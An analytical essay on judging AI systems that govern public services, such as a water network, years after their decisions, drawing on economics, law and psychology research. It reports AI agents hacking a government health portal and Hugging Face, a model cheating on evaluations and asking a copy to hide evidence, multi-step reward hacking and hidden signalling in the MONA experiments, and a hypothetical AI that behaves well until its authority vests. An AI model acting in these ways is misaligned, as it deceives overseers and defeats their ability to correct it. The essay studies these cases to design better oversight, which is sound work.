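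When Argentina returned to democracy in December 1983, voters filled all 254 seats in the lower house at once. The constitution required elections for half the seats every two years, so half of the new deputies could serve only two years instead of the usual four. Each party's delegation from each province divided its members into two groups, and a public draw on 20 January 1984 gave one group the longer terms. *Term Length and Political Performance* (Dal Bó and Rossi, 2008) follows the 246 deputies who neither resigned nor died over the next two years, while both groups were in office.

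Argentine deputies with four-year terms worked harder than those with two-year terms, according to J-PAL's *Term Length and the Effort of Politicians in Argentina*, a summary of the published study by a research network that specialises in randomised trials. They attended 2.5 percentage points more floor sessions than the two-year deputies, who averaged 79.8%, and 6.3 points more committee meetings, where the two-year deputies averaged 50.8%. About twice as many of their bills became law. On an index combining six measures of effort, the difference was a modest 0.21 standard deviations. Theories of electoral discipline had predicted the opposite, since voters would judge deputies with short terms sooner.

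Argentina repeated the exercise in 2001, when it assigned senators terms of two, four or six years by lot. Longer terms raised an index of three measures by 0.46 standard deviations. Senators with four- or six-year terms introduced 49% more bills than those with two-year terms.

Campaigning does not seem to explain the gap between deputies with short and long terms. It should have widened the gap in the short-term deputies' second year, as the election approached, but overall the gap did not widen. Senators with six-year terms also did more than those with four-year terms in the first two years, when neither group was campaigning. Dal Bó and Rossi instead favour an "investment logic". A bill took 327 days on average to pass, not counting drafting time, and only a quarter of the deputies won re-election, so a deputy with a two-year term had good reason to doubt that new work would produce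 results before they left office. Deputies in safe seats, who could expect to stay anyway, responded less to the length of their terms.

This is encouraging for deferred evaluation, but besides delaying the verdict on the deputies, a longer term guaranteed that they would still be in office when their work produced results. The evidence from safe seats suggests that this guarantee was what mattered. A council that postpones its verdict for ten years but can remove the AI within hours offers no such guarantee. It could offer one only by making the AI harder to remove, which would be a dangerous way to encourage long-term thinking.

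Dal Bó and Rossi measured legislators' effort, but a hard-working legislature can still pass short-sighted laws. Their study covered terms of two to six years, and they warn against assuming that ever longer terms would keep helping.

Arkansas, Illinois and Texas provide a second lottery. After redrawing their electoral districts, they randomly give some state senators two-year terms and others four-year terms. Titiunik (2016), in *Drawing Your Senator from a Jar*, found that the two-year senators abstained more often, introduced fewer bills, and raised and spent more campaign money, without seeming any more responsive to their voters. She cautions that an experiment on individual senators can't fully predict the effect of lengthening everyone's term, because legislators react to one another.

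An AI that runs a water system resembles an executive more than a legislator. Cipullo, Franzoni and Klarin (2025), in *Fiscal policy and politicians' term length*, studied American states that moved their governors from two-year to four-year terms between 1937 and 2008. State spending and revenue both fell by about 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points of GDP. Most of the fall came from current spending and federal grants, and it occurred mainly where the governor expected a close race. This is consistent with governors feeling less need to spend before an election when they have more time. But lower spending isn't necessarily more far-sighted, as the water example shows. The states also chose when to change their rules.

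Lengthening the wait is also very different from removing the verdict. In Chile, an unexpected reform barred a third of mayors from running again while they were in the middle of their terms. Julia Hélie used the reform to study discretionary and opaque purchasing by municipalities between 2016 and 2024, which she treated as a sign of misuse of public money. Her results suggest that this purchasing increased once mayors could no longer seek re-election. An AI that expects to be retired before its verdict may be in much the same position.

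### How much a clean record proves

Titiunik distinguishes two purposes of elections. Under a *sanctioning* model, politicians behave well because they fear losing the next election. Under a *selection* model, voters try to pick people who would behave well anyway, and term length should make little difference to conduct. A deferred verdict on an AI could serve either purpose. The bonus model uses sanctions. Its shareholders know how much care a given bonus will produce, so they can pay on quite weak evidence. If the AI doesn't respond to rewards, the council has to work out from the AI's record what kind of system it is, which requires much stronger evidence.

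To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the risks in the water example are constant, and that careful management leads to a major failure once in 50 years on average and careless management once in 10. The chance of getting through t years without a failure is e^(−0.02t) for a careful system and e^(−0.10t) for a careless one. Dividing the first by the second gives the *likelihood ratio*, e^(0.08t), which is the factor by which a clean record should raise the council's odds that the system is careful.

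| Years without a failure | Chance if careful | Chance if careless | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 94% | 74% | 1.3 to 1 |
| 10 | 82% | 37% | 2.2 to 1 |
| 20 | 67% | 14% | 5 to 1 |
| 37.5 | 47% | 2% | 20 to 1 |

If the council began with no idea which kind of system it had, three clean years would raise its confidence that the system was careful from 50% to 56%. Ten years would raise it to 69%. Reaching 95% would require a ratio of about 20 to 1, which takes more than 37 years. Even a careful system is more likely than not to fail at least once in that time.

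How long to wait depends heavily on how the risk changes over time. With the delayed, climbing risk of the original example, three clean years would provide no evidence, and ten would give a ratio of only 1.8 to 1. But if the risk kept rising at the same pace, the ratio would pass 20 to 1 in the nineteenth year, about half the time it takes with constant risks. With slow decay of this kind, nearly all the evidence comes from the later years of a record, so a council that shortened its wait from ten years to five would lose most of the evidence it was waiting for.

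Failures are stronger evidence than survival. Under the constant risks, a major failure at the end of the first year would count against the system by 4.6 to 1, which outweighs the evidence from ten years without one. A first failure after 20 years would be neutral, because even careful systems have often had one by then. The council therefore has good reason to reopen the question whenever a failure occurs, instead of waiting for a preset date.

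Using more regions would also shorten the wait, and is the most attractive way to do so. Ten regions that fail independently of one another provide ten years of evidence every year, and if none had a failure, the ratio would reach 20 to 1 in about three years and nine months. The council should not require all ten to have clean records, though, because ten regions run by careful systems have a 53% chance of at least one failure in that time. It would have to count the failures and compare the number with what careful and careless systems would each produce.

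This calculation assumes that each region provides independent evidence, which isn't always true when copies of one AI model run them all. If the model cuts maintenance everywhere, pipes in the ten regions still burst mostly independently, so the council learns quickly. But the copies may also share a mistake, such as a bad assumption about drought, that does no harm until a drought hits all ten regions at once. Watching ten regions gives the council hardly more evidence about such a mistake than watching one.

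If half of the extra risk from careless management came from local causes and half from a shared flaw, ten clean regions would take about seven years to reach 20 to 1. If nine-tenths were shared, they would take about 20 years. The council would not know which figure applied, since it would not know about the flaw. It could learn more by giving some of the regions to differently built systems, but their records would be only indirect evidence about the first system.

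### Misconduct comes to light sooner

These long waits are for policies whose effects take time to appear. If an AI breaks into a database or falsifies an inspection report, the act is already wrong when it happens. The evidence may be in the AI's logs from that day, and how soon it is discovered depends on who is looking for it.

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) described it as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. The agent was not an AI governor, and OpenAI reported no evidence that it had reached patient records. But the case has an unusually complete timeline because the Australian government later released almost 100 pages of messages about it.

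The agent entered the portal early on 19 June, Australian time, after failing to get non-public data from another agency, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, about eight weeks later, after a retrospective review of billions of evaluation and training runs. It emailed the responsible agency, Services Australia, on 10 September. Staff there found the message almost 36 hours later, in a daily check of an inbox for tip-offs from the public. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email.

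Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that 84 days passed between the first access and OpenAI's notification of the agency. OpenAI knew about the breach for roughly the last third of that time. The company publishes reports of misaligned behaviour on several tracks, and the slowest is for cases that affect a third party. The government's own systems had not detected the breach.

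The attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, came to light much faster because Hugging Face noticed it, whereas OpenAI took weeks to find the Medicare breach in its records. The attack took place on 11–13 July, Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

Misconduct can surface within days or months, while the effects of a change in maintenance policy may take a decade or more to show, so a single deferred verdict would suit neither very well. If the water council learns in the second year that its AI has falsified inspection reports, it should suspend the system then, because it gains nothing by waiting for the pipes to burst. Better logs, and outsiders with the right to search them, would catch more of this misconduct than a longer deferral would.

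Two incidents are a small sample, however, and the measured delays are biased short because they exclude breaches that nobody has found. OpenAI found the Medicare breach only because it still had the records and went back through them. Some misconduct by AI governors could plausibly take years to emerge, particularly if the system controlled the records that would reveal it. A long look-back period would still be useful in those cases, provided someone had kept the logs.

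## Whether a later verdict changes what the AI does

A verdict in the tenth year can make the water AI more careful in its second year only if some mechanism links the two. The mechanism could be deterrence, if the AI expects the verdict and has something to lose. It could be training, if the developer uses verdicts as training data so that later versions behave differently. Or it could be selection, if the council trusts the developers and methods that have done well and drops the rest.

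### A pension that a corrupt official loses

In *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, Becker and Stigler (1974) proposed a way to stop police officers and inspectors from taking bribes when the government catches only some of those who do. The government would pay officials more than they could earn elsewhere, with part of the extra as a pension that they forfeit if dismissed.

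Olken, in *14.770*, a set of MIT lecture slides on corruption, describes the official's choice with four quantities. She earns w in the job and could earn v outside it. A bribe is worth b, and the government detects it with probability p, in which case she falls back to v. Honesty therefore pays if

w − v ≥ b × (1 − p) / p

If the bribe is €50,000 and the government detects half of all bribes, the job must be worth at least €50,000 more to her than the alternative. If it detects one in ten, the job must be worth at least €450,000 more.

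A high wage does little to restrain an official in her last week, because she is about to give it up anyway. But she can still lose her pension on her last day, just as she could in every earlier year. The government can recover the cost by charging an entrance fee for such a well-paid job, so the pension largely returns the official's own money.

*Pension Forfeiture and Police Misconduct* (Johnsen and Marcus, 2020) applies the economics of high wages to police pensions, which officers in some American states can forfeit for misconduct. Equable, which studies public pensions, counts 23 state forfeiture laws that cover police officers. They usually apply to an officer who is guilty of a felony or an unlawful killing, or who pleads no contest to one. An officer whose policing strategy failed keeps the pension, so the laws are a precedent for penalising a crime years later but not for judging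 a policy by its results.

In the simplest version of the theory, an employer should monitor very little and rely on enormous penalties. Dickens, Katz and colleagues (1989), in *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle*, asked why real firms spend so much on watching their staff. The most plausible reasons they found were that the law restricts penalty clauses in contracts and that harsh punishments damage morale. Neither reason obviously applies to software. But the AI's "pension" is further authority. A council that detects one fault in ten would have to put nine times as much authority at stake as a council that detects half of them, so hiring more inspectors would be much safer.

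### What the AI would have to value

The threat of dismissal works on an AI only if the AI prefers keeping its authority to losing it, cares in its second year about what will happen to it in its tenth, and expects the council to act on the verdict. A banker already cares about her bonus because she has her own uses for money, but an AI doesn't have to be built to care about authority. A developer might sensibly avoid building one that does, because it would have a reason to resist losing that authority.

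A deferred penalty might not make an AI less short-termist, even if the AI cares about keeping its authority. A banker who makes bad loans often cares a good deal about her own future and too little about the bank's, and deferral ties her future to the bank's. An AI might instead discount the whole future, including its own. If it gives a burst main in the tenth year a twentieth of the weight of a saving today, it will presumably give losing control of the sewers in the tenth year a twentieth of the weight too. A late penalty works least well against this kind of short-termism, and the council would have to impose it sooner for it to have any effect.

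An AI might also want authority because it wants the region to have good water. The threat would then work but add little, since the AI already has a reason to look after the pipes. Deterrence would make the biggest difference to a system that wants authority for some other purpose, cares about the distant future and expects the verdict, but this is also the kind of system a council should least want to promote.

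### Good behaviour until the authority vests

Suppose an AI has aims that the council would reject if it knew about them. If the AI pursues them now, the council will notice and remove it, but if it manages the water supply well for ten years, it will also get control of the sewers and perhaps lighter supervision. A patient system would therefore behave well until its authority vested, and the council would see the same record as it would from a system with good aims.

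Suppose misusing its present powers is worth 1 unit to the AI, and misusing the powers it would have after vesting is worth 20. If it does not discount the future, it does better to wait as long as it has more than a 5% chance of still being in place. A longer deferral changes this choice only by lowering that chance. If the operator replaces models so often that only 5% of them last ten years, a wait of more than ten years would lower the chance below 5%, but it would also remove most of the incentive for every other system. An AI that expected its successor to share its aims might not mind being replaced.

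Becker and Stigler's officials do not pose this problem in the same way, because a police officer collects her pension when she leaves the force and gives up her authority. A corrupt officer who stayed honest for thirty years to get the pension can do little harm with it. The council, however, would reward the AI with more power, which is closer to promising a possibly corrupt officer that she will become chief of police if nobody catches her first.

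A longer record doesn't solve the problem, although it does help against careless systems. Take 100 systems with the constant failure rates from the water example (one major failure in 50 years if careful, one in 10 if careless). Suppose 60 of the systems are careful, 30 are careless, and 10 are careful only until their authority vests. Among those with no failure in 20 years, the shares would be:

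| Kind of system | Share at the start | Share of those with 20 clean years |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 60% | 79% |
| Careless | 30% | 8% |
| Careful only until authority vests | 10% | 13% |

The council has removed most of the careless systems, but waiting systems now make up a larger share of those that remain, because they survive as often as the careful ones. The council would learn more by looking for direct evidence of the systems' aims, for instance in their logs or written reasoning, than by letting another ten years pass.

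The argument is not evidence that any existing AI has such aims, and it depends on a system keeping them stable for years. The region would also have done well during the 20 years. If the council never let the authority vest, and always kept the practical power to take it back, a patient system might go on behaving well indefinitely. The danger therefore comes mostly from the council planning a date on which it will relax its control.

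METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, raised a related worry after testing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). The model cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly, and OpenAI reported a kind of incident in which it tried to instruct another copy of itself to hide evidence. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught this, because it suggested that the company would catch worse tendencies too. But METR said it could become more concerned if future models showed many fewer faults, because they might have learned to evade detection.

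### Training on consequences

Training can change what an AI does even if the AI doesn't fear or want anything. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many responses, something scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers often get the scores from people who rate the responses immediately, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They could instead base the scores on a deferred verdict, which would take into account what happened afterwards.

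Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of score in *RLHS*. They trained small chatbots to advise people on shopping, restaurants and university courses. In the shopping task, the chatbot could see the price and eight features of each of three products, such as a television's resolution, but the customer had to ask about them. The customer might need an 8K screen when none of the three televisions had one.

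A larger language model played the customers and rated the advice. In the RLHF version, it gave its rating at the end of the conversation. In the other version, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, it received a simulated outcome before rating, such as whether the television the customer had bought was 8K. Each task had 10,000 comparisons for training and another 1,000 for validation.

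As RLHF training went on, the simulated customers' satisfaction rose and the real value of their purchases fell. The chatbot had learned to claim that products met requirements when they didn't. When training used hindsight ratings instead, satisfaction and real value rose together.

Liang and colleagues then tested both shopping chatbots on 200 people. Each person asked about the products, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and participants rated the service again. "True utility" is −1 for buying a product that fails the requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying a suitable product, depending on how its price compares with that of the cheapest suitable one.

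| Average result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| First satisfaction rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost identical, so on their own they gave a developer no reason to prefer the honest chatbot. This is good evidence that judging later can remove an incentive to mislead. Once a customer has bought a television, a chatbot can't change its resolution by having raised the customer's hopes. Liang and colleagues show that the method can work even if the AI's own model of the world simulates the outcomes, as long as the simulation does not depend on what the AI told the customer.

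The simulated wait covered a single purchase, though, and everyone could agree on whether the screen was 8K. Ten years of water policy would be much broader and harder to judge.

Developers have since trained models on real events that took time to resolve. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an AI about 500 forecasting questions each evening, such as whether the next day's high in Dallas will fall in a certain range. The system stores the AI's searches and forecast, looks up the answer the following evening, and only then scores the forecast and updates the model. Three openly available models improved over successive rounds. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) also trained a model on forecasts about real events. The model's Brier score, a measure of error in probability forecasts, improved by 27% over the untrained version.

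So a delayed reward is not in itself a technical barrier. FutureWorld stores a decision and adds the score later, which could in principle work over ten years, though the model that made the decision would probably no longer be in use and the score would be used to train its successor. But unlike these forecasters, who have no control over the weather in Dallas, an AI governor helps cause the results that determine its score.

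An AI that governs for a decade also makes thousands of decisions, so if a main bursts in the tenth year, the training process has to determine which of them caused it. Researchers call this the credit-assignment problem. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI and human well-being, argues that as time horizons grow and feedback becomes sparse and noisy, training tends to rely on whatever signal is plentiful. For the water AI, that signal would probably be the annual accounts, which reward the wrong choice.

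*Rome Wasn't Built in One Turn* (Liu, Che and colleagues, 2026) studied the problem in Freeciv, a computer game in which each player governs a civilisation for many turns. The game shows a running score, but in 26% of the pairs of positions compared under the default rules, the position with the higher current score led to the worse result. In the first tenth of the game, the figure was 55%. Across eight strategy games, it ranged from 8% to 68%.

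Researchers trained a language model to predict which of two game positions would turn out better. They produced some of the training data by saving a game, playing it forward several times and averaging the final scores. On pairs where the current score was misleading, the trained model was right 77.5% of the time. Leading general-purpose models were right 26% to 34% of the time, and warning them that scores could mislead barely helped.

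Liu and colleagues used the judge's predictions to train an AI player. In games starting with 80 turns left, the player improved by 8.94 points on average, 77% more than the next best player, which was trained only on the final score. A verdict at the end was therefore useful, but it worked much better when combined with predictions during the game that were based on real endings. In full games of 120 turns, using a simpler reward early on and the judge's predictions later worked best. A council can't save its region and replay the next decade several times, so it would have far less data to train such a judge on.

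### Teaching the AI to plan for its grade

In Freeciv the final score is the goal, so any plan that raises it is a success. A public verdict is only someone's assessment of how the AI has governed. An AI trained on that assessment might learn to maintain the pipes, but it might also learn to get a better assessment without governing better.

Some ways of doing this take several steps. In its second year, the water AI might move pressure sensors from old pipes to new ones during a routine upgrade. In its sixth year, it might propose that the verdict rely mainly on sensor data. Each step looks harmless and gains the AI little without the other, but together they produce a good verdict on a decaying network.

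Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call this multi-step reward hacking. Their remedy is to train an AI without rewarding it for the later results of its actions. An ordinary system learns to maximise

reward now + expected rewards at all later steps

A MONA system learns to maximise

reward now + an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later

MONA stands for "myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval". Training optimises only one step ahead, so any long-term planning has to come from the overseer's judgment. The AI gains nothing from moving the sensors unless the overseer thinks it is a good idea. Farquhar and colleagues prove, in a formal model of incentives, that such a system has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the present step.

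The researchers compared MONA with ordinary training in three tasks. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, earning part of its reward when the program passed its own tests. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but trivially easy. It got high scores for programs that often failed better tests the researchers had withheld. The model trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests but wrote better programs.

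The second task was to decide on loan applications without using the applicant's nationality. The model first rewrote each application to remove the nationality, while a monitor penalised any mention of it, and then decided from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision 100% of the time and the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time.

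The ordinary version scored higher than anyone could without knowing the nationality, yet it almost never triggered the monitor. It had learned to signal nationality through tone. When the researchers changed an applicant from Welsh to English but kept the finances the same, the summary described them more doubtfully. The MONA version scored about as well as possible without knowing the nationality, and changing the nationality made little difference to its decisions.

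(The monitor may not have caused the concealment. In one run the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the ordinary model still used the hidden signal.)

The third task was a grid game. An AI gets 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 points for each step. A camera ends the game when it sees a box go in, but the AI can score with both boxes if it blocks the camera with one of them. Systems that planned over enough steps learned to block the camera, while the MONA system pushed in one box and stopped.

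*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the rates from the original researchers' released data for a neural-network version of the game. The ordinary system blocked the camera and double-scored in 91.5% of cases and behaved as its designers intended in 7.7%. The MONA system never cheated and behaved as intended in 99.9% of cases.

Those figures depend on an overseer with perfect foresight. Heath also tried an imperfect overseer that had learned from examples which behaviour to approve. In the best run, the AI still never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. This was a small pilot by one independent researcher. It used at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and Heath thinks the AI was mostly undertrained. The AI may have avoided cheating only because it rarely managed to do anything, so the pilot is weak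 evidence that learned overseers are safe.

The most important result for deferred evaluation comes from a variation on the loan task. Farquhar and colleagues gave the rewritten application to a fixed copy of the model, let the copy decide on the loan, and used the result as the approval score, instead of asking an overseer to predict whether the application would be useful. The AI went back to cheating. It learned to slant its summaries so that the copy would pick up the nationality, even though it was still trained to optimize only one step ahead. Restricting the AI's planning no longer prevented cheating once approval depended on what actually happened.

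Farquhar and colleagues rank methods of approval by how strongly they depend on outcomes. At the safer end, overseers approve only actions that they could see themselves using to finish the task. Prediction markets and simulations fall in the middle. At the other end, the overseer waits for the real-world result and scores it, which is equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning and loses all the protection. A deferred verdict used as a training reward belongs in this last group.

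The comparison with bankers does not hold here. Regulators want bankers to think further ahead, and they have decades of experience with how bankers manipulate their results. Rewarding an AI for results ten years away also teaches it to think further ahead, but it may also learn to influence the record and the people who will judge it, and a longer wait gives it more steps in which to do so.

Farquhar and colleagues say RLHS may fix single-step problems, such as flattering a customer, but argue that its use of hindsight creates a risk of multi-step ones. MONA is designed to prevent multi-step problems, but it can leave single-step ones in place. If the water AI can persuade the council's engineers that cutting maintenance is safe, it will get their approval at once, and no later result will count against it. It isn't obvious that anyone can combine the two methods without bringing outcomes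 back into the reward.

One partial solution is to keep verdicts out of the AI's reward and use them to train its overseers. If a verdict shows that the engineers were too optimistic about old pipes, they can judge the next proposal more accurately. The AI would still learn only from what they approve in advance. Its reward would depend indirectly on outcomes, so it could try to distort the evidence the engineers learn from, but it would have much less incentive to do so. The overseers could also use better forecasting tools, although Farquhar and colleagues warn that even a prediction market could go wrong. In the loan task, traders might notice the hidden signal and correctly predict a high score, and the overseer would then approve the trick without understanding it.

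The drawback of MONA is that the AI can't go far beyond what its overseers understand. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo made a move that baffled experts and turned out to be brilliant, and a system trained with MONA would probably never have learned it. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend the method for current systems, partly for this reason. The loss would probably be small for old water pipes, because any competent engineer can see in the first year that cutting replacement by half will cause trouble in the tenth. But if the overseers wanted good accounts before the next election, the AI would learn to produce them.

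### Choosing whose systems to trust next

Selection requires even less of the AI, because the council can keep the systems with good records and drop the others without any of them knowing about the verdict or learning from it. *ReLiveGym* (2026), a test environment that replays weeks of real events to AI agents, includes a small version of this. One method starts three agents at once and, each day, accepts only the decisions of the agent with the best record so far. On the second and seventh days, it drops agents that are performing poorly to save money.

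Dropping agents early makes sense if early results predict later ones. In the first tenth of Freeciv games, the higher-scoring position led to the worse outcome in 55% of pairs, so a council that kept the leader at that stage would have done slightly worse than one that chose at random. Selecting agents on a late verdict avoids this problem, but it takes years, and in the meantime governments have to choose systems by their test scores.

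METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how unreliable those can be. METR gives a model software tasks and estimates its *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. The more than 100 tasks take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it used its intermediate submissions to learn what the hidden tests contained.

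| How METR treats the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Counts it as failure, the usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure |

METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. Transformer notes that, by the usual method, the model was roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. A tester who missed the cheating would have reported a figure more than twenty times as high. A government choosing suppliers by such scores would then have favoured a model because it was good at cheating.

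METR had unusually good access to the model, including its raw written reasoning, and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same standard setup. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post under the terms of that access, though METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result. Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test, so even an honest score may be a poor guide to how they would behave when governing.

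Real consequences are harder to fake than test results. An AI can pass a coding test by already knowing the answers, but that knowledge won't keep a water pipe from leaking. A late verdict can therefore give the people selecting an AI more reliable evidence than a quick test, provided the AI has not also had years to influence the record.

### Who pays once the model has gone

By the tenth year, the operator will probably have replaced the model that cut the maintenance, perhaps several times. Withdrawing authority then affects a successor that did not make the decision and changes nothing for the retired model. This would be a reasonable precaution if the same developer had trained the successor with the same methods, since it might share the fault. If the developer had changed its methods in the third year, the council could be dismissing a careful system for the fault of an earlier one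 with the same name.

The developer is a more promising target. It usually outlasts its models, it wants money, and it decides how to train and test them. If it expects to pay for failures ten years later, it has a reason to build careful systems now, whether or not the systems care about anything. Becker and Stigler's method of deterring officials then works on the company, which is much closer than an AI to the kind of agent they had in mind.

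How well liability deters the developer from cutting corners depends on how likely it is to be held responsible and how much it can pay. Suppose the developer could spend €30 million on extra testing, and that skipping it would lead to a €300 million failure in the tenth year. If a court would certainly make the developer pay, the testing is worthwhile. If there is only a 50% chance that an inquiry will trace the failure to the developer, because the failure could also be blamed on the council's budget or a contractor's changes, the expected bill is €150 million, which is still more than the testing costs. But if the developer has only €50 million in assets, the same 50% chance makes its expected bill at most €25 million, so it will skip the testing.

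Delay makes this worse. A company that discounts future costs at an extra 10% a year gives a bill due in ten years about 37% of the weight of one due today, so it treats €25 million as about €9 million. The company might also have new owners by then, or no longer exist.

Liability insurance could help here, although regulators try to stop bankers from insuring their bonuses. An insurer can inspect the developer's testing every year and charge more if the testing is poor. But it will struggle to price a risk nobody has seen before, and it may refuse to cover the worst disasters.

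The council could also require a bond, like Becker and Stigler's entrance fee, which the developer would pay at the start and get back with interest if the verdict is good. The council would hold the money even if the developer went bankrupt, but the developer would still give less weight to a loss that is years away. In the example, the bond would have to be about €163 million for a 50% chance of losing it in ten years to outweigh the €30 million cost of testing. Tying up that much money for so long would cost the developer the equivalent of about €103 million today, which it would want to recover in the contract price. The council would do better to pay for the testing itself and check the results.

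With a four-year wait, a bond of about €90 million would be enough and would cost the developer about €30 million. But in the water example, hardly any of the expected damage from the cut appears in the first four years, so the developer would usually get the bond back before the pipes began to fail.

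## Who gives the verdict, and by what standard

Before a developer loses its bond or an AI loses its authority, someone has to decide that the AI governed badly. They could judge a decision by what the AI could have known at the time (an *ex ante* standard) or by how it turned out (an *ex post* standard).

Suppose that in its second year the water AI considers building a reserve pipeline to a neighbouring region. The pipeline would cost €60 million and prevent €400 million of losses in a severe drought. The best hydrologists put the chance of such a drought in the next ten years at 5%, so the expected saving is only €20 million, and the AI turns the pipeline down. In the seventh year the drought comes. The AI has cost the region €340 million by an ex post standard, but by an ex ante standard it made the right decision and was unlucky.

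The maintenance cut is the opposite case. It is a bad decision on the day the AI makes it, because the expected damage over ten years is larger than the saving. But if the region is lucky and has no major failure in those years, an ex post judge sees €100 million saved and no harm done, and gives the AI authority over the sewers.

People usually object that judging by results is unfair to the unlucky. This is a good reason for bank regulators to want something close to fault before they take back a bonus, but it matters much less for software. Even with software, though, a council that judges by results will sometimes dismiss a good governor and promote a reckless one. The problem shrinks when there are many similar decisions. Luck would mostly cancel out over 500 separate repairs, but it can't cancel out over a single event such as the drought.

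If an ex ante standard judges the AI only on what it could have known in its second year, it isn't obvious why anyone should wait until the tenth year to apply it. The best reason to wait is that results show judges where to look. Until a main bursts, nobody has much reason to read an old maintenance file. Afterwards, an inquiry might find that the AI had inspection reports of heavy corrosion and left them out of its advice. Results also test forecasts. If the AI gave 20 unrelated risks a 5% chance each and nine of them happened, its forecasts were bad, even if each one looked reasonable at the time.

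### Judges who know how it turned out

People who try to apply an ex ante standard tend to drift towards the ex post one. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave participants a short account of an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. He had first told each of four groups that a different outcome had happened, and had told a fifth group no outcome. The fifth group gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while the group told that the British had won gave it 57%.

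This is *hindsight bias*. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003, a reprint of the original paper), Fischhoff reports that participants were largely unaware that knowing the outcome had affected them. In a second experiment, he asked people to answer as if they didn't know the outcome, and they still overestimated what they would have known.

Attempts to repeat the study have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists two failures, one of them from 2025, and one success, which repeated the second experiment with 890 people. The wider finding has other support, though. In 2004 Rebecca Guilbault and colleagues combined 95 studies of hindsight bias and found a moderate average effect of about 0.39 standard deviations.

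A 1995 experiment is closer to the council's position. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked people whether a city should pay for extra precautions against a flood. Three-quarters of those who considered the question in advance thought a flood too unlikely to justify the cost. A majority of a separate group, who were told that the flood had happened, found the city's decision not to pay negligent. A procedure meant to reduce this hindsight bias made no significant difference.

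Even a judge who remembers the original odds may think worse of a decision because it ended badly, a tendency called *outcome bias*. *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) describes five studies of medical decisions and gambles. In one case, a bypass operation would relieve a 55-year-old man's chest pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients died from the operation. His doctor went ahead with it. Participants read either that the operation had succeeded or that the man had died, and rated the doctor's thinking.

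The first study had only 20 participants, all students. They knew everything relevant that the doctor had known, and generally believed that outcomes should not count, yet almost half rated the same decisions more highly when they had turned out well. Most of the others gave equal ratings. Baron and Hershey also asked participants whether they would let the decision-maker decide for them, which is almost exactly what a council decides when it lets an AI's authority vest. Participants were more willing after a good outcome.

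Some of the students recognised a case they had already rated and repeated their answer, which probably hid part of the effect. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated the first study with 692 people, showing the good and bad outcomes to different participants, and again found outcome bias. The evidence for outcome bias is therefore somewhat cleaner than the evidence for the result of Fischhoff's original experiment.

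### The courts' answer, and what to seal

Company law faces the same problem. Under the *business judgment rule*, courts in Delaware and elsewhere in the United States presume that directors were informed, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company. Unless someone rebuts that presumption, the court will not judge whether the decision was wise.

In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court held the directors of Trans Union liable for approving a sale of the company at a two-hour meeting without properly examining the price, even though the buyer had offered $55 a share when the shares were trading at about $38. In 2009, a Delaware court dismissed claims that Citigroup's directors should be held liable for the company's enormous losses on subprime mortgages. It thought the shareholders were asking it to second-guess a business risk with hindsight.

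The rule would suit an AI governor less well. Thorough preparation is some evidence that a human board took care, because it takes time that careless directors would rather not spend. An AI can easily produce a thousand pages of analysis for any decision, including one it has already settled on. Courts also presume good faith, which is part of what a verdict on an AI is supposed to establish. Courts protect risk-taking partly because shareholders can spread their money over many companies, but residents have only one water supply.

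The council can still borrow the courts' reliance on what was on the table when the directors decided. To do so in the tenth year, it would need an archive that the AI does not control to receive sealed copies of certain records on the day of each major decision:

- The AI's forecasts, as probabilities of specific events by specific dates, both for the option it chose and for those it rejected.
- The raw data available to it, including readings it did not use.
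- Its logs and written reasoning, and the version of the model, preferably in a form that someone can run again.
- The council's own instructions and budget, since a later council may be tempted to blame the AI for following orders.
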